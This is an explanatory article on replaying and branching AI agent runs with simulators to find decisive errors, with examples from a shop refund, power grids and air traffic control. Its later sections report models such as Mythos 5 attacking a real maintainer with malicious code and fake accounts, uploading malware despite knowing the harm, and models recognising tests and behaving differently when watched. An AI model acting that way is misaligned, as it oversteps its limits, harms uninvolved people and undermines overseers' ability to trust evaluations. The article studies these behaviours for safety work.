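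If the operator redraws the decision, the chance of a wrongful payment drops from 100%, the recorded outcome, to 60%. Redrawing the lookup also lowers it to 60%, because the agent then makes the decision again. Redrawing the payment leaves it at 100%. The lookup and the decision both have an effect of 40 percentage points, although the lookup had nothing to do with the failure.

Shah chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, that step is the decision to refund. Shah calls it the *point of commitment*, the last point at which deciding again can still rescue the run.

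The rule depends on having enough continuations. If redrawing a late step would rescue one run in twenty, ten continuations will probably miss it, and the rule will select an earlier step. The last step at which a run can be rescued also may not be the step where the error began. Suppose the shop's agent usually checks its sums before paying but skipped the check this time. The rule would select the skipped check rather than the original miscalculation. This is useful to an operator deciding where to put an approval point, but it could mislead an investigator trying to find out how the error arose.

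### When two steps fail together

Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose the shop's payment form displays the total already refunded on an order. The customer gets too much only if the agent skips the list of refunds and then overlooks the figure on the form. Assume each mistake has a 30% chance of happening again if the agent redraws that step, whatever it did at the other one.

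Overpayment is certain if the operator keeps both original mistakes. If she keeps one and redraws the other, the chance of overpayment is 30%. If she redraws both, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

If she tests each step while holding the other mistake in place, each redraw lowers the chance of overpayment from 100% to 30%, so each step gets 70 points of blame. That makes 140 points, but redrawing both steps lowers the chance by only 91, so this method counts some of the blame twice. If she instead tests each step while redrawing the other, each original mistake raises the chance from 9% to 30%. Each step then gets only 21 points, which leaves more than half of the 91 points unassigned.

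The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result, averages each step's contribution over the possible orders. The starting point, with both steps redrawn, is 9%. Holding the first mistake in place adds 21 points, and then holding the second adds 70. In the opposite order, the second mistake adds 21 and the first adds 70. Each step therefore averages 45.5 points, and the two add up to the full 91.

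Shah tested the method on a synthetic model with this structure and a third, irrelevant step. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, close to the exact values. In another synthetic model, the point-of-commitment rule correctly identified the second of three steps. These tests check the calculations against known answers, but Shah didn't test the methods on real agents' failures.

Real agents' steps depend on one another, which makes it difficult to test them separately. To hold the second mistake while redrawing the first, the tool may have to make an agent pay €134 just after it has read about the €50 refund, which the agent might never do by itself. The number of combinations also doubles with every additional step, so Shah's tool samples random orders within a fixed budget. The tool is therefore better suited to a few suspicious steps than to a whole run.

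### Where the override comes from

The easiest way for the operator to find an alternative action is to sample the agent's decision again several times. Any action that differs from the original is one the agent might really have taken. But this gives her only the actions the agent proposes. The shop's agent might propose a €134 voucher on its second try and never propose checking the payment records.

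**Minimal corrections from a language model.** *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to correct each step of a failed run. The model receives the earlier steps, the step in question and feedback on the failure, then proposes three small edits. CausalFlow applies each edit and recomputes the rest of the run. A step counts as responsible for the failure if at least one edit to it makes the run succeed, and CausalFlow keeps the successful edit that changes the least text.

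It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%): 52% in school arithmetic, 41% in programming, 45% in medical web research and 22% in difficult web questions. An operator would probably see lower rates. The programming repairs passed real tests, but for the web tasks a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. A manual check of 30 repairs for each web task found that 9% and 14% of the accepted repairs were wrong. The model that wrote the edits could also see the correct answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 6 points in medical research and by 21 points on the difficult web questions.

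Trying every step several times also makes a lucky recovery more likely. An agent with a 10% chance of recovering by itself has a 27% chance of doing so at least once in three tries. In programming, where the tests were real, asking the model to criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80% of failures, about twice as many as CausalFlow. But the rewrites were larger, so it is harder to tell from them which step was wrong.

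**An edited plan.** DoVer, by Ma and colleagues, works on teams of agents in which a coordinator plans and gives instructions to the others. These teams often abandon a plan and start another, and each attempt can contain its own mistake. DoVer therefore divides the run wherever the coordinator made a new plan. For each attempt, it uses a language model to guess what went wrong and rewrite either the plan or one instruction. It then restores the saved state at that point and runs the team three times with the edit.

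The edited runs succeeded in 17.6% of cases on two sets of harder research and web tasks, 27.5% on an easier set, and 49% on mathematics problems. These are percentages of runs, while CausalFlow's rate is the percentage of failures that at least one of its many edits could repair, so the figures can't show which method works better. Ma and colleagues also compared DoVer with two methods that revise the answer after the run has ended, neither of which rescued any of 26 failed tasks. That comparison doesn't show how many runs would have succeeded after a restart with the original instruction.

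DoVer also shows why the operator should check that the agent followed the override. Between 29% and 67% of the tests on the three research and web sets were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't do what the edit asked. In one, the coordinator told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down a single page. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three of the inconclusive tasks. In another test, the browsing agent did follow an instruction to open a file, which it had already opened in the original run, and the task still failed. That was evidence against the diagnosis.

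The override can be the idea of the shop's operator, who may know things that aren't in the run, as when she vaguely remembered the customer's name. She can also ask questions unrelated to correcting a mistake, such as whether the customer would have accepted a voucher.

An override such as listing the refunds is a fairer test, because someone could reasonably have chosen it without knowing about the €50. After the overpayment she does know about it, and that hindsight could lead her to override the payment with €84, which would assume the answer.

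### When only a few steps can be replayed

Testing one override at each step of a 60-step run takes 300 continuations, at five per step. An operator with a customer waiting might have time to test only three or four steps.

A step's position alone is a poor guide to whether it was decisive. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was correct 67–96% of the time in the collections they examined, mostly because of how annotators had labelled failures without a clear decisive step. For failures with a step that replay could confirm, the rule was little better than chance. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early. In Canale and Soulis's test, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17 points.

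Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a small statistical model to predict which events matter before anyone replays them. It uses 13 features that take little computation, such as how central an event is in the flow of messages, whether it stored something in memory, and signs of uncertainty. On types of run absent from its training data, the five events it selected included 93% of those that replay had ranked as most influential. Five events selected at random included 45%, and the last five events included 29%.

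That is a big improvement, but the test conditions were favorable. Most of the runs were adapted from question-answering and similar datasets, and the replays were deterministic. An event also counted as "influential" if deleting it changed the run a lot, which doesn't necessarily mean that an override there would lead to a better outcome. Cha and colleagues prefer real replay when the budget allows it.

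For a short run like the refund, the operator can reasonably have a model read the transcript, then replay the step it identifies and the ones around it. On Who&When, a model that only reads the transcript often gets within three steps of the decisive one. On LongRCA's longer runs, the best method came within five steps only 37% of the time, so the operator should also replay other candidates, such as the points where the agent made a new plan and the last decision before each irreversible action.

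The operator can also use redrawing to do a binary search for the point of commitment. She redraws a step in the middle of the run. If some continuations succeed, the point of commitment is at that step or later, and she searches the second half. If none do, she searches the first half. For 60 steps, this takes about six rounds, or 30 continuations at five per round. But five failures in a row can be bad luck, and the search doesn't work if the agent makes the same mistake on every redraw.

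### When the agent returns to its old course

Sometimes an agent carries out the override and then goes back to what it was doing. In the example with the planted instruction, the operator might force the agent to ask a colleague instead of deciding to refund. The instruction is still in the history, so the agent may obey it at the next step. The branch then ends as badly as the original, and she could wrongly conclude that the decision to refund didn't matter. She should delete the planted instruction from the history and branch again. If the agent now acts correctly, the instruction was causing it to go back to the refund.

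An early lookup can fail in a similar way because it leaves the later decision to the agent, which can repeat its mistake, as Canale and Soulis observed. The agent did so in the fifth continuation of the refund. The operator could place the lookup immediately before the payment or combine it with a reminder of the deduction rule.

Two separate mistakes can also hide each other. If the agent used an outdated policy that refunds 25% and also missed the €50 deduction, it would pay €167.50 instead of the correct €84. Correcting only the policy gives €134, and correcting only the deduction gives €117.50. If the operator checks only whether the refund is correct, each override looks useless by itself, so she has to try them together.

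Editing the history can't undo what the agent has already done to the environment. If the agent created a wrong voucher three steps ago, deleting that step from its history leaves the voucher in the database. The agent then continues from a situation that could hardly have arisen in reality. In such cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend either branching before the event or changing the history and the environment together.

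Once a combination of changes works, the operator can remove them one at a time to find out which ones the good outcome needs.

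## Choosing what simulates the future

Since the original run's log can't supply the replies after an override, the operator has to choose a simulator that can.

There are three main kinds:

| Simulator | What it gets right | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy of the real software | The software's actual rules, data and bugs | Building the copy and keeping it current | Everything outside the software |
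| Engineered domain model (equations or rules that specialists write for one field) | Behaviour that follows known laws, such as the flow of electricity | Specialist work and good forecasts | Whatever its builders left out |
| Learned world model | Common patterns, even where nobody has a copy or equations | Little per prediction, but a lot of testing | Rare events, and facts missing from its input |

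Many simulators combine these methods. The shop's operator, for example, could use the software copy and the dummy payment service, with a language model playing the customer.

### A copy of the software

A copy is usually the best choice for software the shop controls, because it runs the same code. If the real refund form has a bug that makes it ignore earlier refunds, the copy will have that bug too, but a simulator written from the policy document would not.

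*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of simulators for agents, gives four reasons not to experiment on the real system: trials are expensive, mistakes are hard to undo, feedback comes only after the action, and real environments are hard to run in parallel. A copy of the system helps with all four problems, but only for the parts the shop can copy.

Engineers have to write substitutes for the rest, and these can be too reliable. If a dummy payment service approves every transaction, the operator will never see the branch in which the bank rejects a refund to an expired card and the agent offers a voucher, then retries the refund as well. The dummy service should fail about as often as the real one, and in the same ways. It also has to be realistic enough that the agent doesn't notice the simulation and behave differently.

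### Testing a change to a power grid

Grid operators can calculate how a power grid will behave, even though they can't copy it. A line overheats if it carries too much current. If it then disconnects, its power shifts to other lines and may overload them, which can end in a blackout. Operators can relieve a line by paying power stations to change their output. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), managing such congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024. Operators can also reroute power by switching lines or rearranging the connections inside substations. Rerouting is much cheaper, but one switch can change the flows in many places, so operators need to test a change before making it.

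Grid2Op is an open-source simulation framework from RTE, the French grid operator. As *RL2Grid* (2025) describes, it calculates the flows from the equations for alternating current and includes the lines' heat limits. It also limits how quickly generators can change their output and how soon an operator can reconnect a line. Researchers have mostly used it in competitions between automated controllers, but its `simulate` function does what a human operator needs before a change. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* gives examples that work roughly like this:

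1. Simulate doing nothing for the next few time steps. If no line overloads, leave the grid alone.
2. Otherwise, draw up a short list of actions, from experience or with an algorithm.
3. Apply each action to the forecast demand and generation for the next time step, and calculate the load on every line.
4. Continue from that simulated state, with further planned actions or none, and record how long the grid stays in a acceptable condition.
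5. Carry out only the first action of the best plan. At the next time step, start again from the new state of the grid.

The documentation warns that a poor forecast produces poor results, and suggests stress tests. The program raises demand and generation in small steps up to 10%, or disconnects one line at a time, and picks the action that withstands the most of these changes. Suppose one rearrangement loads the busiest line to 85% of its limit and another loads it to 92%. If the first overloads the grid whenever a neighbouring line fails and the second doesn't, the operator should choose the second despite the higher load.

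The tool for these stress tests is simplified. Grid2Op's *Simulator* page notes that the tool ignores the waiting times for switching, doesn't drain batteries and never disconnects an overloaded line automatically. A plan that switches the same line twice in quick succession could pass the test, even though the real grid wouldn't allow it.

Control room operators still do much of this by hand. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues report in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) that operators, with little automated support, explore remedies through simulations based on their own experience.

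One exception is GridOptions, which the Dutch grid operator TenneT uses for a part of its network with nine adjustable substations. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe it in *GridOptions Tool* (2024). In the evening, operators check whether any line is forecast to be overloaded the next day. A fast, simplified calculation screens the possible configurations for every time step, both with all equipment working and with any single element out of service. The program combines the best configurations into plans for the day and selects 20 to 30 of these plans. TenneT's regular power-flow software recalculates them in full, and operators see only those results. In these calculations, fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

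The first version in use tests a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast, because running the whole search daily was too slow and would have made the operators study unfamiliar plans each evening. The developers revise the list with the operators from time to time. They also recommend checking the plans afterwards against real measurements, since day-ahead data usually contain errors.

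In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four needed no help and nobody failed. The operators' trust in such tools was moderate, at 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated the workload as minimal, but the researchers had picked two of them for their excellent results. None of the tasks involved a poor recommendation, so the study doesn't show whether the operators would notice one.

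*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* reports that planners at two European grid operators are testing its method. The EU-funded project AI4REALNET has released AINETUS, an open-source grid assistant that combines recommendations with fast power-flow calculations and estimates of uncertainty (Enlit World, *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*).

Language models are also entering this work, mostly to suggest actions rather than predict their results. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent called GridDebugAgent. After a simulated line failure, a power-flow calculation finds excessive voltage at two points. The agent lowers the generators' settings and repeats the calculation, which shows no more violations. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey, finds that such checks are becoming a central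 design principle for agents in power systems. The language model's understanding of electricity matters less when a calculation can reject its bad suggestions, but the calculation checks only the limits that the engineers included.

### Testing a clearance in air traffic control

A clearance is a controller's permission for an aircraft to follow a certain route or fly at a certain altitude. Suppose a pilot asks to climb to avoid turbulence. Under the FAA rules, a US controller can test the request as a trial plan:

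1. The software has already predicted every aircraft's path from its flight plan, forecast winds, its performance and its radar track.
2. The controller enters the new altitude as a trial plan, which leaves the active flight plan unchanged.
3. The software recalculates the path and looks for conflicts with other aircraft or with restricted airspace.
4. If there are no alerts, the controller should make every effort to grant the request, unless it would probably cause problems in another sector. If there are alerts, the controller can try a different altitude or route.
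5. The controller gives the clearance and updates the flight plan.

The rules also allow controllers to use the prediction for planning, but not to use a predicted position in place of the radar position. If the wind forecast is missing, they can continue to use trial plans as long as they bear in mind that the predictions may be wrong. The shop's operator should treat a simulated account balance the same way, using it to help choose an action but still reading the real balance before she commits.

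According to SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, the last-minute collision warning looks one or two minutes ahead and usually projects each aircraft along its present track. The tool that controllers use to check clearances looks up to five to eight minutes ahead and may also use the flight plan. Over a longer period, the simulator needs information about what the pilots intend to do.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a rule-based system that both simulates and chooses clearances. It is meant for airspace with fixed, parallel lanes. Every few seconds, Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic, varying the wind and how quickly pilots respond. It also checks what would happen if radio contact failed and every aircraft followed its last clearance for 15 minutes.

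If two aircraft are heading towards each other at the same altitude, Mallard first tries moving both to parallel lanes. Then it simulates the whole sector again, because one of the two may now be in the way of a third aircraft. If there is a new conflict, it tries to solve that, or goes back and tries another solution, such as a descent. It accepts the first safe plan it finds, even if a better one exists. If it finds none within three levels of changes, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a human controller.

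UK controllers who walked through examples found Mallard's reasoning familiar. In early tests on a few training scenarios, Mallard resolved conflicts without causing new ones. But these tests used the same airspace simulator that Mallard plans with, so they can't reveal the simulator's mistakes. The full evaluation had not yet been done.

Air traffic controllers have tested related tools. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* reports that controllers had better situational awareness with "what-if" tools, which test a clearance, and "what-else" tools. The tests included simulations and a shadow-mode trial. Unmanned Airspace describes an experiment in which eight controllers, each with over ten years' experience, used a conflict-detection tool both alone and with AI advice on solutions. The experiment automated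 the pilots and neighbouring sectors, so the simulated people were simpler than real ones.

Aerospace America reports that an AI agent from the UK's Project Bluebird directed recorded traffic over London while human controllers directed recorded traffic in the airspace above. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance, and the project planned live trials for 2026. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that people judge the agents because good air traffic control is hard to express in numbers. A simulator can count conflicts, but controllers also care about whether a solution is tidy and easy for colleagues to take over.

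### Learned world models

Many of an agent's actions involve systems that developers can neither copy nor simulate with equations. The shop can't copy the courier's website, for instance. In such cases, a learned world model can predict what comes next from the current state and an action. Developers can train one on records of past interactions or ask a general language model what a click or command will return.

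Using a language model to predict replies needs few resources and works almost anywhere, but it simulates lookups poorly. Asked to "list all refunds on this order", the model can write a convincing list, but it has no information about the €50 refund, which isn't in the history. Since most orders have no earlier refunds, its most likely prediction is an empty list, which is as misleading as one from out-of-date payment records. More training won't solve this, because the model would need access to the payment records, and the database could then answer the query directly.

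World models are more useful when the result can be inferred from what they have been shown. A model may correctly predict, for example, that submitting the courier's claim form twice will create a duplicate claim. But *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* warns that models soon stop being useful when they no longer match the real environment, and that a confidently wrong model can be worse than none.

Even a small error rate matters in a long branch. Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets 20 steps in a row right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. Other cases work out as follows:

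| Accuracy per step | 5 steps all correct | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 78% |

To get a 20-step branch entirely right nine times out of ten, the model needs an accuracy of about 99.5% per step.

In practice, the errors probably won't be independent, partly because some cases are much harder than others. If nine tickets in ten are routine and the model predicts every step of them correctly, but it is right only 70% of the time on the unusual tenth, its average accuracy is still 97%. About 90% of all 20-step branches are then entirely correct, compared with 54% if errors were independent. But on the unusual tickets, which an operator is most likely to question, fewer than one branch in a thousand is entirely correct.

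Accuracy can also fall as a branch gets longer, because the history grows and the agent may reach situations that were rare in the training data. The 54% would then be too high.

An early mistake also tends to cause later ones. If the model wrongly predicts that a payment failed, the simulated agent may pay again, apologise to the customer and open a ticket with the bank. This doesn't affect the 54% of branches without any mistake, but the other 46% can end up far from reality. Some mistakes are harmless, though. A wrong time on a receipt doesn't matter if the operator only wants to know how much the customer will get.

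The shop can measure all this on its own past runs. To test single steps, engineers give the model the recorded state and action and compare its prediction with the recorded reply. They should then let it continue from its own predictions for 5, 10 and 20 steps, because nobody corrects it in a real branch. They should count errors in the amounts paid separately from trivial errors, and errors on unusual tickets separately from errors on routine ones.

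These tests cover only actions the agent took. To test overrides, the engineers can compare the world model's predictions with the software copy's results where they have one. They can also keep runs of predicted steps short by sending every lookup to the copy's database and using the world model only for what the copy lacks.

### Customers, drivers and markets

Even a perfect copy of the shop's software doesn't contain the customer. If the agent offers €84, the customer may accept, argue, or complain publicly. The operator can have a language model play the customer, but these simulated users have known weaknesses.

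Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, point out that simulated users tend to be too cooperative. A simulated customer who politely answers every question won't reveal what the agent does when someone insists on the full amount. The paper's system, DIVERT, looks for such problems by branching conversations. It saves a snapshot before every user message, and a language model picks the message where a different answer would change the agent's behaviour the most. DIVERT then generates three alternatives with the same basic goal, chooses the one least similar to the original and continues the conversation from there.

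The test used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Running twelve full conversations per task exposed failures in an average of 78 tasks per domain. Replacing four of them with branches raised that average to 81 and found about 19% more failed conversations for the same amount of text from the agent.

In the airline tests, however, a language model judged that 28% of the ordinary simulated customer messages and 25% of DIVERT's alternatives missed the intent of the task, so the simulated customers may have caused some of the failures. DIVERT can help an operator find out what could go wrong, but because it deliberately chooses unusual replies, the share of its branches that fail isn't an estimate of how often real conversations would fail.

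For a forecast, the shop should check the simulated customers against real ones. If a third of past customers objected to a reduced refund, but only one in twenty simulated customers does, the branches will understate how likely the customer is to object to the €84. The simulated customer should also be given the same information the real one has. The real customer knows about the earlier €50, and may or may not mention it, but hasn't seen the shop's internal notes.

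Another option is to represent people's reactions by a few deliberately different cases. Mallard tests what happens if pilots respond late or not at all, rather than imitating a pilot's personality. The shop could do the same with a customer who accepts, one who disputes the amount and one who never replies. This doesn't give the operator probabilities, but she may not need them if the action turns out well in all three cases.

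Recorded behaviour also has the advantage of coming from real people, but they were reacting to the original action. If engineers replay recorded traffic and make an automated car brake earlier, the recorded car behind it continues as before and may drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Similarly, recorded prices work well enough for testing a trading agent's small orders, but a large sale would have lowered the price, and the record doesn't contain that drop. To test the earlier braking or the large sale, the simulator needs drivers or buyers that can react.

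### How far, how many and how detailed

He and Lim call their proposal for previews "simulation-in-the-loop". It leaves designers to choose how far ahead to simulate, how many futures to show and how much detail to include. They didn't run an experiment to find the best settings, but the control-room tools give some idea of how these choices work in practice.

**Depth.** In He and Lim's travel example, the cheap itinerary has a short connection with a 30% risk of delay. A preview that ended with the booking would show only the low price, so the simulation has to extend to the connection. Continuing through the hotel and the return journey would cover more consequences, but errors would accumulate and the traveller would have more to read.

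The right depth also depends on how much time there is to decide. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports on two sessions with operators in TenneT's control room. Operators have more time a day ahead than close to real time, but the forecasts are less certain. The paper therefore proposes that they explore several forecasts a day ahead without committing to a plan. On the day itself, they would prepare a set of plans that they can put into effect in stages. After a sudden outage, they would ask for one quick solution, with the calculation limited to about five minutes. GridOptions doesn't yet let operators steer the search in this way.

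For the refund, a sensible end point is the customer's first reply after the payment. By then the overpayment and any immediate objection are visible. The simulator cannot predict whether the customer will shop there again next year.

**Breadth.** The later flight and the different airport give the traveller a real choice, which four itineraries with the same short connection would not. He and Lim therefore want the futures to differ in ways that matter to the decision. To do this, GridOptions groups plans by the substations they use, then chooses a few from each group that do best on different goals, such as low line loads or few switching operations. The shop could group overrides by what the customer receives, so the operator doesn't have to compare five differently worded emails that all offer €84.

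He and Lim contrast running real code, which is slow but precise, with a quick sketch by a language model, which may leave out or invent something important. The 30% delay risk could come from years of flight records or from a language model's guess and would look the same on the screen, so the preview should show where the number came from.

GridOptions uses both levels of detail, screening many configurations with a rough calculation and checking the remaining plans with a precise one. The shop's operator can do something similar by having a language model sketch ten possible overrides and running the three most promising in the software copy. The rough stage can wrongly reject a good option, so it makes sense to also run one or two randomly chosen overrides from those it rejected. If those often do well in the copy, the sketches aren't good enough to decide which branches to run.

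## Checking that the agent acts in a simulation as it would in reality

Even if every simulated reply is accurate, the agent may act differently in the branch if it notices the simulation. Suppose the shop's dummy payment service returns transaction numbers that begin with "TEST". The agent might become more careful because it suspects that someone is grading it, which would make it look safer than it is. Or it might become careless because no real money is at stake, which would make it look more dangerous.

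*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *evaluation awareness*, where a model suspects that someone is testing its conduct, from *simulation awareness*, where it suspects that its surroundings aren't real. A model in a cybersecurity exercise may expect the network to be simulated without suspecting that anyone is testing its conduct. It can also mistake the real world for part of the exercise.

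### Replaying an attack on a real person

This seemed to happen in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing models' hacking skills. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI reports no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

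Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues used replay to find out whether it would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real:

1. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code and had the usual software summarise its work so far. Agents on long tasks often continue from such a summary when their history gets too long.
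2. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the tools' replies.
5. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

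They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. From about four clarifications on, the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack just as often as before, including in all 25 continuations with 16 clarifications. When they also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still continued the attack in 3 of 25. With so few continuations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

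An operator therefore has to run the branch to find out what an agent will do, because she can't predict it by asking whether the action would be harmful. She should also be wary of the agent's reasons. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

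The replay began when the attack was well under way, so part of the effect may come from the model's tendency to finish what it had started. A branch from an earlier step might have gone better.

Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The other six often did so even though they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between words and actions.

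Järviniemi and colleagues also placed models in 100 other simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. These newer models may be better behaved, or they may have acted differently because they suspected that their conduct was being tested. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the newer models raised that suspicion much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

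OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the incident because it might have acted differently on the real internet. They still recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because models also say this about real surroundings. They cite a rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's real internal traffic.

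### When the agent takes reality for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents. In each, the prompt told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

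Anthropic's first account, in July, was that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. Its September assessment also cites biased reasoning and recklessness. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% as such evidence. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because only the copies were asked directly. The original model didn't address the question in 27% of cases, but in the other 72% it described the results as part of the simulation.

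Anthropic then replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the upload and added signs that the surroundings were real. The share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It stopped uploading by the original route only when told unambiguously that the connection led to the public internet, and in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload.

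The timing of the reminder also mattered. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came last in the history, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without one, the model never stopped. For the refund, this is another reason to put a reminder of the deduction rule immediately before the payment.

In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic then replayed the run and found that the model kept attacking in most continuations, so the original stop was less reassuring than it looked.

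The shop could cause a milder version of this problem by leaving the word "sandbox" in the description of a live payment tool, so its engineers should look for misleading cues in both the live system and the copy.

### How often models recognise tests

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. Using a method from Needham and colleagues' *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), they gave complete runs to separate copies of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. The copies correctly classified 98.9–100% of runs from standard tests, but misclassified 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The tests were usually recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

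A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it while working. In the AISI scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 2% of runs, but identified the test in 45% when asked afterwards. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs in two groups of tests designed to reveal bad conduct, and in 0.018% of real conversations. All of these figures except the 45% count only what a model writes in its reasoning, so they may miss some cases.

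When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, all three of their measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in live use. This is encouraging for branches that start from a real ticket, because most of the history is genuine and the cues that suggest a test come mainly from replies the simulator adds later.

### Forecasting a new model's behaviour

Williams and colleagues used the same kind of replay to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. Another model checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers repeated the measurement on live conversations. Their data covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

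For prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Across all kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed this much, replay was right 84% of the time.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the live rate, but the worst was off by a factor of 21. That forecast was for how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the live rate was 35.2. On average, replay also did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many of those rates had hardly changed.

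To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This works like a placebo branch for a whole service. The model and conversations are the same, so any systematic difference from live use comes from the replay environment. Most of the largest errors came from that environment. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

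Tools are especially hard to imitate. In a test on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, one language model simulated the tools' replies, and another tried to tell which of two runs was real and which was simulated. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services. The shop could give its simulator similar help, but the agent might still notice differences that a language model misses.

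*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to the refund. The Brazilian digital bank Nubank tested its customer-service agents on simulated customers and tool replies. Across four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries, failure scores in simulation correlated strongly with those from real conversations. Four versions are very few for a correlation, and two of the authors work for the company that makes the simulator. But Nubank uses the simulation only to choose candidates, which it then tests on real customers. In one of these tests, a model chosen in simulation raised the share of cases resolved without a request for human help by 8.82 percentage points.

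A forecast covers only the kinds of situation that the replay includes. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the AISI cybersecurity scenarios, Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for Sol. Both results can be right, since most coding tasks don't give a model an exercise it can't solve. A replay can also easily miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

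### Comparing live choices with the branch

The shop can check whether its own agent behaves the same way in a branch as it does live. The comparison has to include decisions made after simulated replies have entered the history. The first decision after restoring a snapshot is not enough, because if the history is identical, the agent has seen nothing that could reveal the simulation, and any difference comes from chance or from how the model is running.

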